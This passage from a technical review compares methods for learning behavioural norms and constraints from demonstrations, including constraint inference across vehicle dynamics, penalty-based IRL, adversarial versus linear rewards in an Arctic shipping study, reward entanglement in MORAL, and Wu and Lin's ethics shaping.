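To test this, Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars avoiding a round obstacle, one agile and the other with less than half as much control over speed and steering. They ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm on about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals, and computed the true tubes separately with a numerical solver. The learned constraints resembled the tubes, and Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to thin coverage of some states. The less agile car had a larger tube. The agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle, which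 may explain why earlier studies with agile robots seemed to recover the true constraint.

The drivers' norm is "don't hit things", but the learned constraint also depends on their brakes, so the norm can't be read directly from it. A truck that brakes at only 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A constraint learned from trucks is therefore too cautious for a car with better brakes, because it forbids the car from being 40 metres from a tree at that speed even though the car could stop in time.

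Qadri and colleagues say that the same happens in the other direction, from a moderately agile system to a clumsier one, but this doesn't follow if the agile system can do everything the clumsier one can. A truck that can avoid the tree is never in a state from which even a car would hit it, so the car's constraint doesn't rule out anything the truck could safely do. Anwar and colleagues' successful transfer from the simulated ant to an ant with two disabled legs was in this easier direction.

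As future work, Qadri and colleagues propose learning a constraint from each of several systems with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all of these constraints forbid. With the car and the truck, this would forbid only the car's 25 metres. The result is still not the tree itself, but it gets closer to it as the most agile demonstrator becomes more agile. They also suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on the dynamics.

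### Demonstrators with different tasks

Varied tasks are the main remedy for lack of occasion. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) use them in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. Their method assumes that the cost function is known and looks for trajectories with a lower cost than the demonstrated one. If the demonstrator was optimal, each of these trajectories must break the constraint somewhere. Suppose one of them passes through two cells that no demonstration has visited. At least one of the two must be forbidden, but the learner can't tell which. If a demonstration of another task then passes through the first cell, the second must be the forbidden one. The method recovers a part of the constraint that is guaranteed to be correct, and Chou and colleagues also analyse which parts safe demonstrations can reveal.

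Kim and colleagues object that this method needs special solvers and has to sample evenly from all the better trajectories, which is difficult in large problems. Their own algorithm trains one policy for each task and chooses a single constraint that, on average over the tasks, penalises these policies as much as possible compared with the experts. With only one task, the easiest way to do this is to forbid everything the expert didn't visit. With more tasks, another expert may visit some of those places, and a constraint that forbids those places then scores worse.

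Kim and colleagues also calculate that identifying the constraint completely would take one expert policy for every combination of state and action, so a grid with 36 cells and 4 moves would need 144. Each policy must be optimal for its task, none may be a mixture of the others, and the constraint must prevent every expert from earning a higher reward. They consider this unrealistic and aim instead for a learner that is nearly as safe and successful as the experts on new tasks. A moderate number of experts is enough for this if the training tasks and the new tasks are drawn at random from the same distribution. The number depends on the length of the task and the variety of candidate constraints, but not directly on the number of states. The guarantee covers average performance across tasks, so the learner could still break a norm that matters only in a rare task.

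The main test was a maze in which a simulated ant could walk through the walls at a cost of 1 per step. The experts, who avoided the walls, demonstrated ten tasks with different combinations of start and goal. The learner inferred false walls when trained on a single task, and these would have blocked more than half of the tasks. It recovered the maze approximately when trained on all ten, and its policies then matched the experts' rewards and violations.

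Kim and colleagues also learned ten separate constraints and combined them afterwards, but neither averaging them nor taking the maximum worked. The maximum forbids whatever any one of the constraints forbids, so it includes everything that any of them forbids by mistake. They don't report trying the minimum, which Qadri and colleagues propose for different dynamics and which would forbid only what all ten constraints forbid.

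Restricting the kinds of constraint the learner may consider can substitute for some of this variety. In two tests with a single task, Kim and colleagues allowed only constraints that were linear in the ant's velocity or position, and the learner found the true limit both times. This works if the designer already knows roughly what kind of rule to look for.

Varying the task helps less with the other explanations. An expert who hates puddles will avoid them on every errand, and a truck that is too heavy for the bridge cannot cross it on any trip. To rule these explanations out, the learner needs demonstrators with different preferences and vehicles.

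### Learning the constraint as a penalty

Demonstrations hardly distinguish a ban from a large penalty, so a learner might as well look for a penalty. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth show in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this also simplifies the computation. ICRL has three nested problems: choosing a constraint $c$, setting a weight $\lambda$ on violations, and finding the best policy for the reward $r-\lambda c$. If every positive multiple of a candidate constraint is also a candidate, the learner doesn't need a separate weight, because $\lambda c$ is itself a candidate. The problem then reduces to ordinary IRL with a known reward $r$ and an unknown penalty.

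Hugessen and colleagues compared this approach with ICRL on the five simulated robots from Liu and colleagues' benchmark. Their basic version broke the constraints less often than ICRL on most summary measures, and an improved version also collected more reward before the first violation. The most useful improvement was an extra term in the training objective that keeps the penalty close to zero on everything the experts did. The improved version handled imperfect data about as well as ICRL. On the half-cheetah, both methods had violation rates near zero even when 80% of the demonstrations contained violations. The comparison doesn't show that IRL is always better, because results varied a lot between runs and, as Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge, their implementation also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the ICRL baseline.

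A penalty that is large enough in one place may be too small in another. If the penalty is 5 and the forbidden street saves 8 units in a new town, the agent will take that street. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) find in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that learning a correction to the reward takes fewer samples than learning a constraint, but the correction may fail to keep the agent safe in a new environment, where a transferred constraint does better.

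Hugessen and colleagues maintain that their approach loses nothing in transfer. The two positions are compatible if the user carries over only the shape of the penalty, treats the learned function as a constraint in the new town, and lets the training algorithm raise the penalty above 8. But this assumes that the norm is a ban. If the original drivers would have used the street to save 8 units, the agent is now stricter than they were.

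### Demonstrators who make mistakes

The discussion so far has assumed that the demonstrators know what they are doing. Maximum entropy IRL allows for random errors, and Kim and colleagues tested their method on experts whose actions included random noise. The learner no longer recovered the exact constraint, but its policy earned more reward than the noisy expert's and was just as safe. Their theory guarantees only that the learner will be about as safe as the expert, so if the expert sometimes breaks the norm, the learner may too.

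People who are still learning make mistakes that aren't random, because the mistakes become rarer over time. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from these mistakes if the observer sees the person's actions but not their rewards. The answer depends on how the person learns.

One assumption is that the person has "no regret", which means that their average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn the best action by guessing at each step that it is the person's latest action. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total loss from these guesses is at most 1 more than the upper bound on the person's total loss.

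An observer can't count on demonstrations to show more than which action is right. Suppose a person takes the same action every time from the start. This person has no regret if that action is the only good one or if all the actions are equally good. No method can infer an accurate reward in both cases, so in the worst case the total error grows in proportion to time. This is a serious limitation for learning norms, because a norm concerns the actions that people reject. The observer may learn that a driver is right to stop at a crossing without learning whether driving on would be disastrous or just as good.

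The other assumption is that the person chooses actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with their estimated values, as in the maximum entropy model, and that these estimates converge to the true values. The frequency of every action then carries information about the values, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a simple estimate based on the logarithms of these frequencies becomes accurate. If the person's total estimation error grows like the square root of time, the observer's total error grows at the same rate, up to a logarithmic factor, so the average error per step tends to zero.

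The guarantee is weakest for rare actions. It applies only once the person has tried every action, and the bound on the error is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest one. This multiplies the bound by 2 for two routes that a driver uses equally often, and by about 150 for the street with a penalty of 5. The observer also has to know how consistently the person chooses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that this model of choice may not describe people's limited rationality, since following it perfectly requires exact estimates of every action's value.

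Suppose a driver new to a city uses a bus lane on 3 of the first 100 trips, all three in the first week, and then learns not to. If the bus lane is otherwise as good as the normal lane, the penalty estimated from these frequencies is $\ln(97/3)$, or about 3.5. Applied to the same log, Scobee and Sastry's method would treat the lane as open to everyone, because it rules out any ban that a demonstrator has broken. An observer who started watching in the second week would see no violations and could not tell a ban from a large penalty.

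### Common practice and obligation

From many experienced, consistent demonstrators, a learner can infer very accurately what people do, but a norm concerns what they ought to do. If nearly everyone drives at up to 130 km/h on a motorway where the limit is 120, the learner will infer a limit of about 130. It may also mistake a habit for a rule, for example in a building where everyone happens to walk on the right.

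More data of the same kind can't show whether people act out of habit or duty if both produce the same behaviour. If people in two towns walk on the right 99% of the time, out of habit in one and duty in the other, every possible record of their walks is equally probable in both towns. Even ten million recorded walks would therefore provide no evidence of a duty. By contrast, an observer can in principle tell a penalty from a ban, given enough time or high enough stakes.

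Hugessen and colleagues have in mind replacing existing control systems, such as those that human operators supervise in power networks. They assume that current practice is safe, meaning that it respects constraints based on a human understanding of safety. Training builds in this assumption through a term that keeps the penalty near zero on everything the experts did. The assumption is reasonable if the operators are well trained and somebody checks their work. But if they routinely overload a line in the evening because nobody has complained yet, the learned constraint will permit overloading.

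Other kinds of evidence can distinguish a habit from a rule that people enforce. Pedestrians who walk on the left in the second town may be reprimanded and may apologise. A record of positions and movements omits these reactions, though a designer could add them. Even then, the learner would only find out what people treat as obligatory. A town can fine people for harmless conduct and tolerate cruelty, and a learner with a complete record of its fines would copy both mistakes.

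## Where linear and deep adversarial methods differ

Every learner faces these gaps in what demonstrations reveal, but the kind of reward it fits affects which norms it can express and whether a new agent can use the result. The Pac-Man method learned weights for four features that its designers had chosen, whereas MORAL learned neural networks by adversarial training. The word "linear" has two meanings in this comparison.

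### Two senses of "linear"

A reward can be linear in its features, so that the learner only has to find one weight per feature. An agent can also combine several objectives linearly, by taking their weighted sum. Noothigattu and colleagues did both. MORAL does only the second, because it represents each expert's reward with a neural network and then takes a weighted sum of the networks' outputs. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' value learner has the same structure.

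MORAL is therefore limited to the convex coverage set however deep its networks are. Even if the networks perfectly measured the earlier driver's motorway (10,0), coast road (0,10) and compromise (4,4), no non-negative weights would select the compromise. MORAL could reach it if somebody demonstrated that route, since a neural reward can favour the roads on it and the demonstrator could be added as another expert. But MORAL would need a new expert for every compromise that a judge might want.

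A non-linear combination can select the compromise without a demonstration. If the agent scores each route by the smaller of its two values, the compromise gets 4 and the other two get 0. This is harder in a task with many steps, because the best next step depends on the totals so far. A driver who has already seen plenty of scenery should hurry, while one who has made good time should head for the coast, so the state has to include running totals. Bandit problems avoid this complication because each choice is scored on its own. Peschl and colleagues note that research on learning trade-offs interactively, including non-linear ones, had mainly studied bandits.

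Two of the methods covered earlier do combine objectives non-linearly. Hard constraints do so because no amount of reward makes up for a violation. Glazier and colleagues' model of deliberation does too, although it combines policies rather than rewards.

### Who supplies the features?

Linear methods need somebody to choose the features. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that choosing them may be most of the work in many tasks, which would cancel out the benefit of IRL. If the feature that matters is missing, the learner can't express the norm, as with the Pac-Man norm that depended on a ghost's colour.

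A missing combination of features is easier to overlook. Suppose ships with weak hulls should avoid thick ice but icebreakers needn't. A linear reward with one feature for ice and another for hull strength can't express this, because it gives ice the same weight for every ship. Somebody has to add a feature that combines the two, whereas a neural network can learn the combination from the same inputs.

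In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters on 3,186 real voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells about 7 km wide and treated each voyage as a series of moves between neighbouring cells. The learners received 20 features: five for weather and ice, six for position relative to the destination, and nine for the ship. One learner fitted a linear reward by maximum causal entropy IRL, and the other fitted a neural reward by adversarial training. The test used ships absent from both learners' training data.

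The neural model gave the ships' actual moves about 1.3 times the probability per decision that the linear model did, and it did better on 36 of the 41 test ships. Its main advantage was avoiding very bad predictions. For one ship, the linear model gave the actual moves a typical probability of 0.6%, compared with 22% for the neural model. Choosing at random among the available moves gives about 15% on average.

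A linear reward can use a ship's features to represent how strongly it favours short routes, but not to give ice more weight for ships with weak hulls. The nine ship features don't change during a voyage, so each adds the same amount to the reward at every step. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues argue that the linear model can't use these features at all, because this amount cancels when the model compares moves. But it cancels only if all routes take the same number of steps. In their model a voyage ends at its destination, so a fixed penalty per step favours short routes and a fixed bonus favours long ones. Consistent with this, when they removed the ship features, the linear model's predictions worsened to no better than random choice.

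In the ice-free Gulf of St. Lawrence, the neural reward's advantage shrank to 8.5%. That fits the idea that its advantage came mainly from representing how ice affects navigation, though this test used a single training run and fewer features.

### Stable and unstable training

In maximum entropy IRL with a linear reward, the log-likelihood of the demonstrations has no local maxima other than the global maximum, so an algorithm that keeps improving the fit will approach the best one. In the Arctic study, three training runs of the linear model produced almost identical weights, with a cosine similarity above 0.9999 (1 means the weights have exactly the same proportions). By contrast, the adversarial rewards in Peschl's thesis varied widely between runs, even with identical demonstrations. The linear guarantee applies only to the fit, so if the features can't express the norm, every run will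 converge on the same wrong reward.

Adversarial training is less stable because the reward changes along with the policy. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes the adversarial reward as non-smooth and dependent on the policy's current behaviour. In the earlier example, the agent's reward for the scenic route fell to zero as its policy came to match the driver's, although the driver's tastes had not changed. *SR-Reward* (2025) notes that no theory shows that adversarial training outperforms learning a reward first and then a policy.

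One response is to damp the changes. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies adversarial IRL to the reasoning of language models, keeps old examples for the discriminator to train on, updates the discriminator several times for each policy update, and limits the size of the reward for each token (a word or piece of a word). If a designer used such a limit for norms, the agent could receive the same penalty for a grave violation as for a much milder one. With a limit of 5, for example, penalties of 8 and 50 would both become 5.

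Another response is to drop the adversary. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, restrict each change to the reward so that the demonstrations never become less probable. They prove this assuming the algorithm can compute the best policy exactly at every step, though even then it may stop at a local optimum. Their practical version only approximates the guarantee, but it matched or outperformed leading methods on simulated robots and on a task that models real animal behaviour. They also cite a proof that an earlier non-adversarial method reaches the best fit only when the reward is linear.

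Adversarial IRL can also struggle when the right behaviour depends on circumstances. Gleave and Habryka placed a simulated car in a valley with a flag on the hill at each end. Reaching one flag earned 100 points and reaching the other lost 100. AIRL found a nearly optimal policy when the good flag was always on the same side. When its side changed at random between episodes, AIRL couldn't reliably find a good policy even from 100 demonstrations, although the state included both flags' positions.

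They conclude that AIRL works well only when the expert has one typical way of behaving. If so, AIRL would be a poor choice for norms with exceptions. But the conclusion is probably too broad, because the warehouse robot in Peschl's thesis learned to rescue workers who started in random places, which also requires different routes in different episodes.

### Data and computing needs

Unlike the linear method, AIRL doesn't have to plan over the whole map for every update, but it uses many simulations. In the Arctic study, it ran 32,000 simulated voyages in 500 rounds of 64.

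AIRL can also handle much more detailed descriptions of the environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that linear methods match the average values of a fixed list of features, while a discriminator learns which measurements best separate the demonstrations from the agent's behaviour. With too little data, it may learn accidental differences, as Peschl's discriminator did when it memorised the demonstrations.

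Linear rewards also make it easier to share data between experts, because a designer can assume that similar experts have similar weights. Gleave and Habryka tested this in a 9-by-9 grid world where one expert liked gold, another liked silver and a third liked both. The learner received 1,000 demonstrations from each of two experts and only a few from the third, and its loss penalized weights that were far from the experts' average. In all five runs, it found a nearly optimal policy for the third expert after two demonstrations. A learner trained only on the third expert's demonstrations needed at least 50 even in its best run.

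The same trick doesn't carry over directly to neural networks. Gleave and Habryka point out that a small change to some of a network's parameters can greatly alter its rewards, while a large change to others may hardly affect them. The networks learned for two experts who share a norm could therefore have very different parameters.

### Inspecting and adding rewards

In the Pac-Man experiment, it was easy to see that the learned reward penalised eating ghosts. MORAL's weights are also easy to read, but each one multiplies the output of a network that is hard to read. If the helper gets a weight of 0.6 and the cleaner gets 0.4, a user can tell whose behaviour matters more, but not whether either network penalises broken vases.

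Researchers can examine a network indirectly, but this takes extra work. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also trained a version of their neural model that inferred a hidden description of each ship from a few of its voyages. To find out what these descriptions contained, they used them to predict the nine known ship features, and accounted for 63% of the variation. Much of the description therefore repeated information the model already had.

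Networks also make it harder to compare the scales of different rewards. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues ran an older implementation of the same kind of model and found that its rewards grew without limit, reaching magnitudes of around 1,000. If a designer chose the weight on a norm when its reward was around 1, the norm could then have a thousand times its intended influence. MORAL rescales each reward after training to reduce this risk. Linear methods also have this problem, as the Pac-Man weights showed, but a designer can at least fix the length of the weight vector, as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does.

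### How a reward becomes entangled with a policy

Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to learn reusable rewards, and new agents trained on those rewards did well in their tests. But when Gleave and Habryka trained a new policy on the learned reward, the new policy failed from most random starting points, even if the policy from the original training did well. Peschl and colleagues also found that performance fell when they trained new policies on AIRL rewards.

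The likely cause is that the discriminator learns only from the steps that the demonstrators and the current policy take. At first the policy behaves almost at random, so the discriminator learns to give low values to many bad steps. As the policy improves, it stops taking those steps, and the training data no longer includes examples that would keep their values low as the discriminator changes. The final reward may be accurate along the paths that the demonstrators and the trained policy take, but badly wrong elsewhere.

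Suppose the reward in the warehouse averages −1 per step for a competent rescuer. In a corner that neither the demonstrators nor the trained policy visits, the network's output has drifted to 0.5. This doesn't affect the trained policy, but a new agent starts with random moves and soon finds the corner. Standing there for a 75-step episode earns it 37.5, while rescuing everybody earns −75.

Fu and colleagues' split into a reward $g$ and a shaping term $h$ doesn't prevent reward errors in unvisited states, because $g$ is still trained only on states that the demonstrators or the policy visit. Linear rewards are less prone to these errors because they apply the same few weights everywhere, so an unvisited state can get a high reward only if at least one of its features adds to the reward.

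Entanglement matters more when a designer adds several rewards together, because the combined agent has to do things that no single expert did. Suppose that cleaning a tile should be worth 1 to MORAL's cleaner and −0.2 to its helper, who loses a little time. With weights of 0.5 each, the total is 0.4, so the agent cleans the tile. But the helper's network was trained on hardly any cleaning and might assign it −3. The total would then be −1, and the agent would leave the tile dirty.

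A judge could correct this by raising the cleaner's weight above 0.75, but that would also reduce the helper's influence wherever the helper's network is accurate. In MORAL's own grid worlds, the agents performed well despite such errors, but the decline that Adikari and colleagues saw with their simulated hopping robot may be an example of the problem.

### Reusing the Arctic rewards

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also tested whether the learned rewards could be reused. They froze each reward, trained a new agent on it from scratch, and measured how often the agent reached its destination. Their main neural model used the discriminator's output directly as the reward. They also tried Fu and colleagues' original version, in which the new agent receives only $g$. The table converts their log-likelihoods into the typical probability that each model assigned to a ship's actual move.

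| Reward | Typical probability of the actual move | New agent reached its destination |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 17% | 18% |
| Neural, discriminator's output | 22% | 59% |
| Neural, $g$ only | 24% | 81% |
| None (random moves) | 15% | 9% |

The agent trained on the linear reward reached its destination in up to 39% of voyages during training, but then arrived less often as it learned to loiter in high-reward waters. Such a reward can be reasonable for comparing routes and still not make arriving worth more than loitering.

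The neural rewards did much better than earlier findings on entanglement would suggest. In the version with hidden ship descriptions, the policy trained alongside the reward reached its destination only 4% of the time, while a new agent trained on the frozen reward did so 59% of the time. The older implementation was far less reliable, averaging 35% with large differences between runs. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues conclude that reuse depends mainly on the form of the reward and the stability of training. However, their new agents operated under the same dynamics, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the dynamics changed.

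The linear reward did better on another measure, planning complete routes. Its routes stayed closest to the real ones, although they stopped short of the destination, while the main neural model's routes were at least 12 times too long. Networks trained to imitate the ships predicted single moves better than any of these rewards, and the best network typically gave the ship's actual move a probability of 44%. A designer who wants only to predict the next move may therefore not need a reward.

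The study also suggests that methods that learn a separate reward for each expert could easily mistake a difference in circumstances for a difference in values. Adding the hidden ship descriptions made the test ships' moves 16.5% less probable. Ships differed a lot in speed, but most of this difference disappeared when Vaidheeswaran and colleagues compared ships on the same route. The model left out the choice of speed, so hidden preferences about speed could still matter.

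### Attempts to make rewards reusable

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute poor reward transfer to the reinforcement learning algorithm rather than AIRL itself. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that uses only the current policy's experience, for stability, and then training the new agent with one that also reuses old experience, for efficiency. They report that this combination significantly improved transfer.

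Their theoretical argument is weaker. It relies on the rank condition from *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which they show holds in almost all large random environments. But the condition also holds on the chessboard where a robot must move every turn, as long as the robot can eventually reach every square. A bonus on white squares is still undetectable there, so the condition doesn't guarantee a transferable reward. Their basic random model also lets an agent jump from any state to any other, which is very unlike a road network.

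Two papers from 2026 take the new environment into account earlier. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a learner that watches drivers on a test track and must then drive in a city. The paper proposes using knowledge of the city while learning from the track. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues let the learner choose the conditions in which the expert demonstrates the task. Their method tries each available set of dynamics in turn, then picks those that would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. They prove guarantees for transfer to any dynamics, and the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations in their experiments.

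For norms, this might mean asking an expert to drive both a car with good brakes and a heavily loaded truck. However, the methods in these papers are designed to recover one expert's reward, while an agent like MORAL's also needs each reward to be accurate in the states it reaches by pursuing the other experts' rewards.

### What a simple norm learner does well

An agent can learn some norms without a reusable reward or a deep network. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2018) assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are trying to do, so their method can learn from recordings of people jogging, shopping or wandering. These are cheaper to collect than demonstrations of the agent's own task.

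The method isn't IRL in the strict sense, because it doesn't look for a reward that explains people's behaviour. It estimates how likely people are to take each action in each state, and adjusts the agent's reward in two cases:

- If people almost never take an action and the agent is more likely to take it than they are, the agent receives a penalty for it.
- If people nearly always take an action and the agent is less likely to take it than they are, the agent receives a bonus for it.

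The size of the adjustment is proportional to the KL divergence between the agent's policy and people's behaviour in that state. Wu and Lin call this "ethics shaping". Unlike potential-based shaping, it is meant to change which policy is best.

In one test, a robot crossed a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk. The room contained 16 babies, five of whom were crying. The robot's own reward did not depend on the babies, and 48,620 routes were equally short. The simulated people wandered at random but usually avoided the quiet babies and comforted any crying ones next to them. With ethics shaping, the robot learned to do both without taking much longer to learn its task. It even comforted more babies than the simulated people did, because a robot trained by reinforcement learning can head towards a distant bonus.

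In two driving tests, the agent hit far fewer injured cats and rescued more elderly people from traffic, while the number of collisions changed little. It earned slightly less reward in the rescue test, where it had to change lanes to reach people.

The designers made the learning easy by choosing the features. In the driving tests, the state recorded the agent's lane and the rough distance to the nearest car and the nearest cat or person in each lane. The learner only had to discover how people behaved around cats, not that cats mattered. This approach may be enough when a designer can name the relevant circumstances but doesn't want to write a rule for each.

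How the method estimates people's behaviour is a bigger weakness. It assumes that each state has one best action and treats every observation as strong evidence for which one it is. If people took one action $n$ times and another $m$ times, the estimated odds in favour of the first are $19^{n-m}$ to 1 at the 95% confidence level Wu and Lin used. If six drivers turn left at a junction and four turn right, the odds are 361 to 1 in favour of left. The method would then treat a slight preference as a near-universal practice, and might penalise an agent for turning right. More data makes this worse unless the actions are almost exactly balanced.

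### Comparisons on the same norms

No study seems to have directly compared linear and adversarial methods at learning norms, so it is hard to say which is better. The Arctic study uses the same data for both, but it doesn't test a norm. It also changes both the type of reward and the training method, since the linear reward was trained without an adversary and the neural ones with one. Training a neural reward without an adversary would show how much of the improvement came from the network alone.

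Liu and colleagues' benchmark gives several methods the same norms and demonstrations, including tasks based on real motorway traffic. But all of the methods use neural networks, so the benchmark compares ways of training them. When the speed and distance limits applied together, the agents broke them about as often as before but earned much less reward.

Peschl and colleagues compare MORAL with ethics shaping and policy orchestration only in a table of capabilities, such as whether each can learn from several experts. Their Delivery grid would suit an experiment that trains a linear learner on counts of people helped, tiles cleaned and vases broken, then retrains it without the vase count. Training new agents on sums of the learned rewards would also show how much entanglement harms each method.

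Of the seven cases compared in the table, only Scobee and Sastry's obstacle test and Peschl's first warehouse experiment used demonstrations from real people.

| Method | Inputs | Form of the norm | Source of the trade-off | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy orchestration: Noothigattu and colleagues | Demonstrations, game score, four features | Part of a linear reward | $\lambda$, set by the user | Pac-Man |
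| Constraint inference: Scobee and Sastry; Glazier and colleagues | Demonstrations, primary reward, model of the environment | Bans, or a penalty for each violation | None for bans; penalties fitted to the demonstrations | Grid worlds, people avoiding an obstacle |
| Weighted rules: Kasenberg and Scheutz | Demonstrations, candidate rules, model of the environment | Temporal-logic rules | Weights inferred from behaviour when rules conflict | 3-by-3 grid |
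| Burning warehouse: Peschl | Demonstrations of the norm, primary reward, simulator | Neural reward | $\lambda$, set by the designer | Small warehouse grids |
| MORAL: Peschl and colleagues | Demonstrations labelled by expert, primary reward, a judge's comparisons | One neural reward per expert | Weights inferred from the comparisons | 6-by-6 and 16-by-16 grids |
| MOCI: Shah and colleagues | Unlabelled demonstrations, features, model of the environment | Forbidden states shared by everyone | Weights inferred for each type of expert | Small grids |
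| Value-system learning: Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | Graded comparisons for each value, one agent's behaviour | No separate form; a norm can only be one of the values | Weights inferred from the agent's behaviour | Simulated firefighters, simulated drivers on Shanghai roads |
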